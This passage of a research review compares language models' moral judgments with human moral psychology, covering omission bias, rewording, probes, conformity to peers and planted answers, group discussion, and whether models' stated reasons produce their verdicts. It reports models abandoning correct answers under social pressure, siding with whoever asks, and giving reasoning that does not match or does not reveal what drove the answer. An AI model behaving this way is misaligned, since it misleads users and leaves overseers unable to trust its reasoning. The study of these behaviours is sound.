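A more serious problem is that refusing to intervene always means answering "no", so a model that favours the word "no" would get the same score as one that avoids acting. This could be happening, because Cheung and colleagues also found that models can flip their decision when the question swaps the meanings of yes and no. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) lists this among the biases that are stronger in models than in people. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by also asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" A model that avoids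 acting should answer "yes", while one that favours "no" should still answer "no".

Even a true omission bias need not come from a moral rule. Training an assistant to be cautious might make it generally reluctant to recommend intervening, and a similar reluctance explained why Chinese students made fewer sacrifices than British students. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but some of the reduction came with more answers of "yes" to both.

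### The same dilemma in other words

If a verdict depends on features of the act, it should stay the same when the dilemma is reworded but the act is not changed. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, July 2026) tested this for five models. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each of 16 dilemmas, and each model rated the original and both new versions on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other).

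GPT-4o gave all three versions of a dilemma the same most probable rating in 75% of cases. The figure was 63% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60% for Qwen-3.7-Max, and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini. Each model's ranking of the dilemmas changed much less, with correlations of at least 0.87 between versions. The models were therefore fairly consistent about which option was better in each dilemma, but how strongly they preferred it depended partly on phrasing. The check included no people, so it cannot show whether they would have been more consistent. Cheung's finding about yes and no is still the clearest evidence that rewording affects people and models differently.

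Other studies vary the context more freely. Kim and Flanigan cite work from 2023 in which models' answers to moral questions depended on the wording, especially in ambiguous cases. They also cite a 2026 study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, which found that models' judgments of conflicts from a Reddit forum were systematically unstable. Wang and Koch mention models that took both sides of the same moral conflict, depending on who was asking.

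A model is sometimes right to change its verdict when the context changes, for example when it learns that the victim consented. To test whether a model follows a rule, researchers need to vary the scenario in some ways that alter the structural description of the act and in others that do not. A model that follows Mikhail's rules should respond to whether the plan needs the victim, and ignore whether the story is about a train or a flood. Researchers who count how often verdicts change without separating these two kinds of variation are measuring how stable the verdicts are, not whether the model uses rules.

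### Looking inside the model

Researchers can record every number a language model computes while it reads a story, which they can't do with a person. They can then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the story describes something wrong. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the model's internal activity contains information about right and wrong in a form that is easy to extract.

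A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The same numbers may also let a probe work out how long the story is, even if length has no effect on the model's verdict. A probe for wrongness may also have learned to detect something that often accompanies it, such as violent words. Stronger evidence comes from changing the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the verdict changes too.

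Success would show that something like a concept of wrongness influences the verdict, but it would not identify a rule, whereas Mikhail's theory also specifies what makes an act wrong. To support that theory, researchers would have to find separate representations of means and side effects, swap one for the other while the language model reads about Ned, and show that its verdict moves towards the one it gives on Oscar. The swap should make little difference if the man on the loop has agreed to be hit. Wang and Koch leave open whether the patterns they found in models' answers correspond to anything in the models' internal representations.

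### An argument for another answer

For most of the models, Wang and Koch could see the probability of each of the seven ratings, which people cannot provide. This let them detect when a model became less certain even if its answer stayed the same. These probabilities were not available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they asked it the same question 20 times and counted how often it gave each rating.

The researchers gave eight models 78 dilemmas, reminded each model of its own answer, and added an argument for a rating on the other side of the scale. The models were the five from the rewording check, plus DeepSeek-V3.2, Phi-4 and a small version of Qwen-2.5.

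Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the pattern most clearly. When the argument favoured a rating two points away, the probability of the model's first answer fell by 54 percentage points and that of the favoured rating rose by 39. When the argument favoured a rating five points away, the probability of the first answer fell by 26 points and that of the favoured rating did not rise. The average still moved towards the argument, so the model must have shifted to ratings in between. Most of the other models also moved a smaller fraction of the distance when the favoured rating was further away, but DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a larger one. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for each argument's persuasiveness, as rated by another model, so worse arguments for distant positions probably don't fully explain it.

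The models moved only part of the way toward a distant view, which suggests that they mostly combine such a view with their own instead of adopting it. But they received a single argument, and they might respond differently when outnumbered.

### Three peers and one ally

In another experiment, Wang and Koch had seven of the models discuss the dilemmas with three peers, which were copies of the same model instructed to argue for particular ratings. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of the cost. Each model rated a dilemma, received the three arguments and rated the dilemma again. The researchers counted it as giving way if the probability of its first answer had fallen below 50%.

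| Peers for and against the model's first view | Five more capable models | Two less capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Three for, none against | 14.5% | 25.9% |
| Two for, one against | 8.7% | 40.2% |
| One for, two against | 7.3% | 69.1% |
| None for, three against | 41.5% | 91.5% |

The high figures for unanimous opposition include changes other than giving in to the group. Models also "gave way" in 14.5% and 25.9% of trials in which everyone supported them. A move from 6 to 7 after everyone supports the model counts as giving way, although the model's answer has only become more certain. Compared with full support, unanimous opposition raised the rate by 27 percentage points in the more capable group and 66 in the less capable one.

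The less capable group has only two models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, which gave way in 90% and 93% of trials. The average for the other five is a poor summary because their rates vary widely: 14% for GPT-5.4-mini, 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 43% for GPT-4o, 52% for Qwen-3.7-Max and 60% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 gave way more often than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so newer models do not necessarily give way less often. The study predates models released since July 2026.

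A single ally made a large difference to the more capable models, as it did to Asch's students. But these peers gave arguments, so the result mixes conformity with persuasion. Persuasion alone could produce the same effect, even if unanimity had no special power. Suppose a model starts with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of its answer, and each argument multiplies or divides the odds by 3. Three opposing arguments lower the odds to 5 to 27, or about 16%, so the model gives way. With two arguments against and one for, the odds are 5 to 3, or about 63%, so it keeps its answer.

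This calculation cannot be the whole explanation, because it implies that a model should be less confident after hearing two opponents and one ally than it was at the start. All five of the more capable models instead became more confident on average, and three of them were more confident with one ally than with three allies. Wang and Koch interpret this as heightened resistance under pressure. A more mundane possibility is that three allies, arguing for slightly different ratings, drew the model away from its exact answer more than one ally did. Experimenters could test this by having every ally argue for the model's exact rating.

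### When the answer is supposedly one's own

Wang and Koch also planted answers that the models had not preferred, varying only who had supposedly given them. The table shows how often four of the models then preferred the planted answer to their original one.

| Supposed source of the answer | GPT-4o | Qwen-3.7-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 91% | 41% | 19% | 13% |
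| The user | 44% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| Another AI | 17% | 14% | 7% | 8% |

When the researchers then argued for a model's real first answer, seven of the eight models kept the planted answer in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it. Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%.

People also defend positions they have committed themselves to, partly because they dislike looking inconsistent. A model may have a better reason, since its only record of what it said earlier is typically the text it is given. A false report of its own answer then looks like evidence that it has already considered the question and reached a conclusion. If this explains GPT-4o's behavior, it accepted the false report too easily but was not necessarily unwilling to reconsider the moral question.

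### Good corrections and bad ones

Giving way is a fault only if the model was right, so Kim and Flanigan tested both helpful and misleading pressure in a June 2026 study. They told nine models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four versions of Llama 3, Mistral-24B and two versions of Qwen3) that experts or most people favoured an answer, without giving any reason. They then compared how often a model corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure with how often it gave up a right answer under misleading pressure.

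On factual questions, models followed strong helpful pressure 40% of the time and strong misleading pressure 32% of the time. The ratio of the helpful rate to the misleading rate averaged 1.58 across the nine models. On moral questions, both rates were 37%, and the ratio averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models distinguish good corrections from bad ones on factual questions but not on moral ones.

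The moral half of this conclusion does not follow. The labels on a set of moral questions determine which answers count as right, and before any pressure the models agreed with those labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If the labels were random, chance would also decide which pressure counted as helpful, and the ratio would be about 1 however good the model's moral judgment was. All nine models, from a very small Llama to GPT-4o, scored between 48% and 53%, which suggests that something about the labels or the format kept the test from measuring moral knowledge.

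The evidence for the factual half is not very strong either. Three of the nine models had ratios below 1, and the difference between the factual and moral ratios was only just significant on a one-sided test. Still, a bare claim about what experts or most people think did change many moral answers, at rates ranging from about one in ten for the largest Llama to two in three for GPT-4o-mini.

Telling models to think independently reduced how often they followed misleading moral pressure from 37% to 16%, and helpful pressure from 37% to 17%. This was to be expected with doubtful labels, but *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar trade-off on factual questions, where the right answers are not in doubt. The study tested 23 models with public weights, released between 2023 and 2026. When several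 peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on a broad test of academic knowledge and 71% on a test of obscure facts.

The researchers tried five kinds of instruction meant to make models more independent, including one of their own to decide on the merits. Instructions that helped models keep right answers also made them less likely to accept right answers from their peers, because an instruction can make a model stick to its answers without helping it identify the wrong ones. The most effective instruction stopped models from abandoning about 8 in every 100 correct answers on the academic test, but also from accepting 15 in every 100 corrections.

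Having the model reason step by step avoided the trade-off in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can often work out the answer. The model kept 7 percentage points more of its right answers and accepted 10 points more of its peers' corrections. Neither rate changed significantly in subjects that depend on recall.

It is unclear which of these situations moral judgment resembles. If verdicts follow from rules applied to features of the act, a model could work out the verdict and use it to check its peers' answers. Kim and Flanigan's results are discouraging, since step-by-step reasoning made models follow misleading moral pressure more often, 51% of the time instead of 37%. But a fair test needs moral questions whose answers nearly everyone accepts on reflection, such as whether Denise may turn the train onto a man to save her hat.

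### Groups of models

Copies of a model can also change their verdict by talking to each other. Keshmirian and colleagues had six language models rate dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds. The models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ, and the newest dated from spring 2025.

In dilemmas like Frank's, where someone directly harms a person for the greater good, groups of models rated the harm as more acceptable than models did alone. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups. All six models showed the effect, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. In dilemmas like Denise's, discussion made no significant difference.

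Human groups have shown a similar shift in some experiments, perhaps because members who favour the sacrifice argue more confidently. That explanation is less plausible for copies of one model, because they start out with much the same view.

Keshmirian and colleagues also applied the analysis that found human groups more sensitive to outcomes but no less sensitive to norms. The pooled results were similar, but individual models differed. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a norm when doing so had the best consequences, while groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some actions with the worst consequences. The paper also suggests that groups become more impartial between strangers and people close to them. This is doubtful because the text reports an increase across the models, but the table gives negative estimates for five of the six.

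### Why similar behaviour can have different causes

Models resemble people in several of these experiments: they favour inaction, resist group pressure better when they have an ally, and accept more harm in groups. But a model can learn what people do without having their reasons, because its training text contains both human arguments and descriptions of experiments like Asch's. In Marr's terms, the resemblance is only in inputs and outputs. Keshmirian and colleagues make the same reservation and use "mechanism" only to mean patterns in the models' answers.

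In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models factual questions along with seven identical wrong answers from peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13% of the time when the peers had no group labels, 17% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 8% when they belonged to another. In a 1990 experiment with people, the corresponding rates were 32%, 58% and 8%. Sharing a group with the peers raised conformity in both cases, but much more in people than in models.

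When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from that group made no difference, while a correct ally from the other group raised conformity to 21%. This is hard to explain by the motive that seems to matter in people, who find it easier to dissent when they are not alone. An ally had a large effect in Wang and Koch's moral discussions, perhaps because it argued for the model's own view.

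The ally's answer seems to matter. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, a peer who gave the correct answer reduced conformity on the test of obscure facts from 71% to 55%. A peer who disagreed with the majority but gave a different wrong answer hardly reduced it, though such a dissenter can reduce conformity in people on some kinds of question. The ally seems to have influenced the models more by providing information about the answer than by providing social support. Repeating the experiments with moral dilemmas and a rating scale would show whether the same holds there.

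### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A model can explain any verdict at length, and its explanation usually matches the verdict. Keshmirian and colleagues had an ethics expert assess a small sample of their models' arguments and another model assess many more, and found the arguments coherent and consistent with the models' moral ratings. But the researchers could not tell from the arguments why the models accepted more harm in groups. Features of language that accompany such shifts in people, such as emotional or abstract wording, did not predict the shift in models. The automatic measures of these features may have been poor, or the cause may not have appeared in the arguments.

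More direct evidence comes from cases where the experimenter knows what changed the answer. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 pieces of step-by-step reasoning, half of them moral, from models that had given in to misleading pressure. In 16% of the moral cases, the reasoning reached the labelled answer but the model then gave the opposite one, so the stated reasons did not produce the verdict. The same happened with 35% of the factual questions.

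In another 82% of the moral cases, the reasoning led to the answer that the pressure favoured. Kim and Flanigan describe this as rationalisation, but it could also be a real change of mind. The model may have accepted that experts knew better and reasoned from there, or it may have settled on the answer first and then found reasons for it. The transcripts look the same either way, as does a participant's explanation in Haidt's interviews. The sample also contains only cases in which a model gave in, so it can't be used to estimate how often reasoning and verdict disagree without pressure.

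Writing out reasons probably affects a model's verdict. If models always fixed the verdict first and wrote the reasons afterwards, asking them to reason before answering should not change the verdict, but it changed many. GPT-4o gave in to misleading moral pressure 13% of the time when it answered at once and 34% of the time when it reasoned first. The written reasons can still be an incomplete account of the verdict. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 2023 finding that a suggested answer can steer a model's reasoning without appearing anywhere in it.

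The planted answers in Wang and Koch's study would make a good test of whether the reasons newer models give reflect what influenced their verdicts. Removing the word "your" from the description of the earlier answer made models significantly less likely to adopt it, so experimenters know one thing that influenced the verdict. They could ask models for their reasons and count how many mention the supposed earlier answer. They could then edit the reasons, for example by replacing the main argument with an irrelevant one, and have the model continue from there. If the verdict stayed the same however the reasons were edited, the original reasons had little influence on it.
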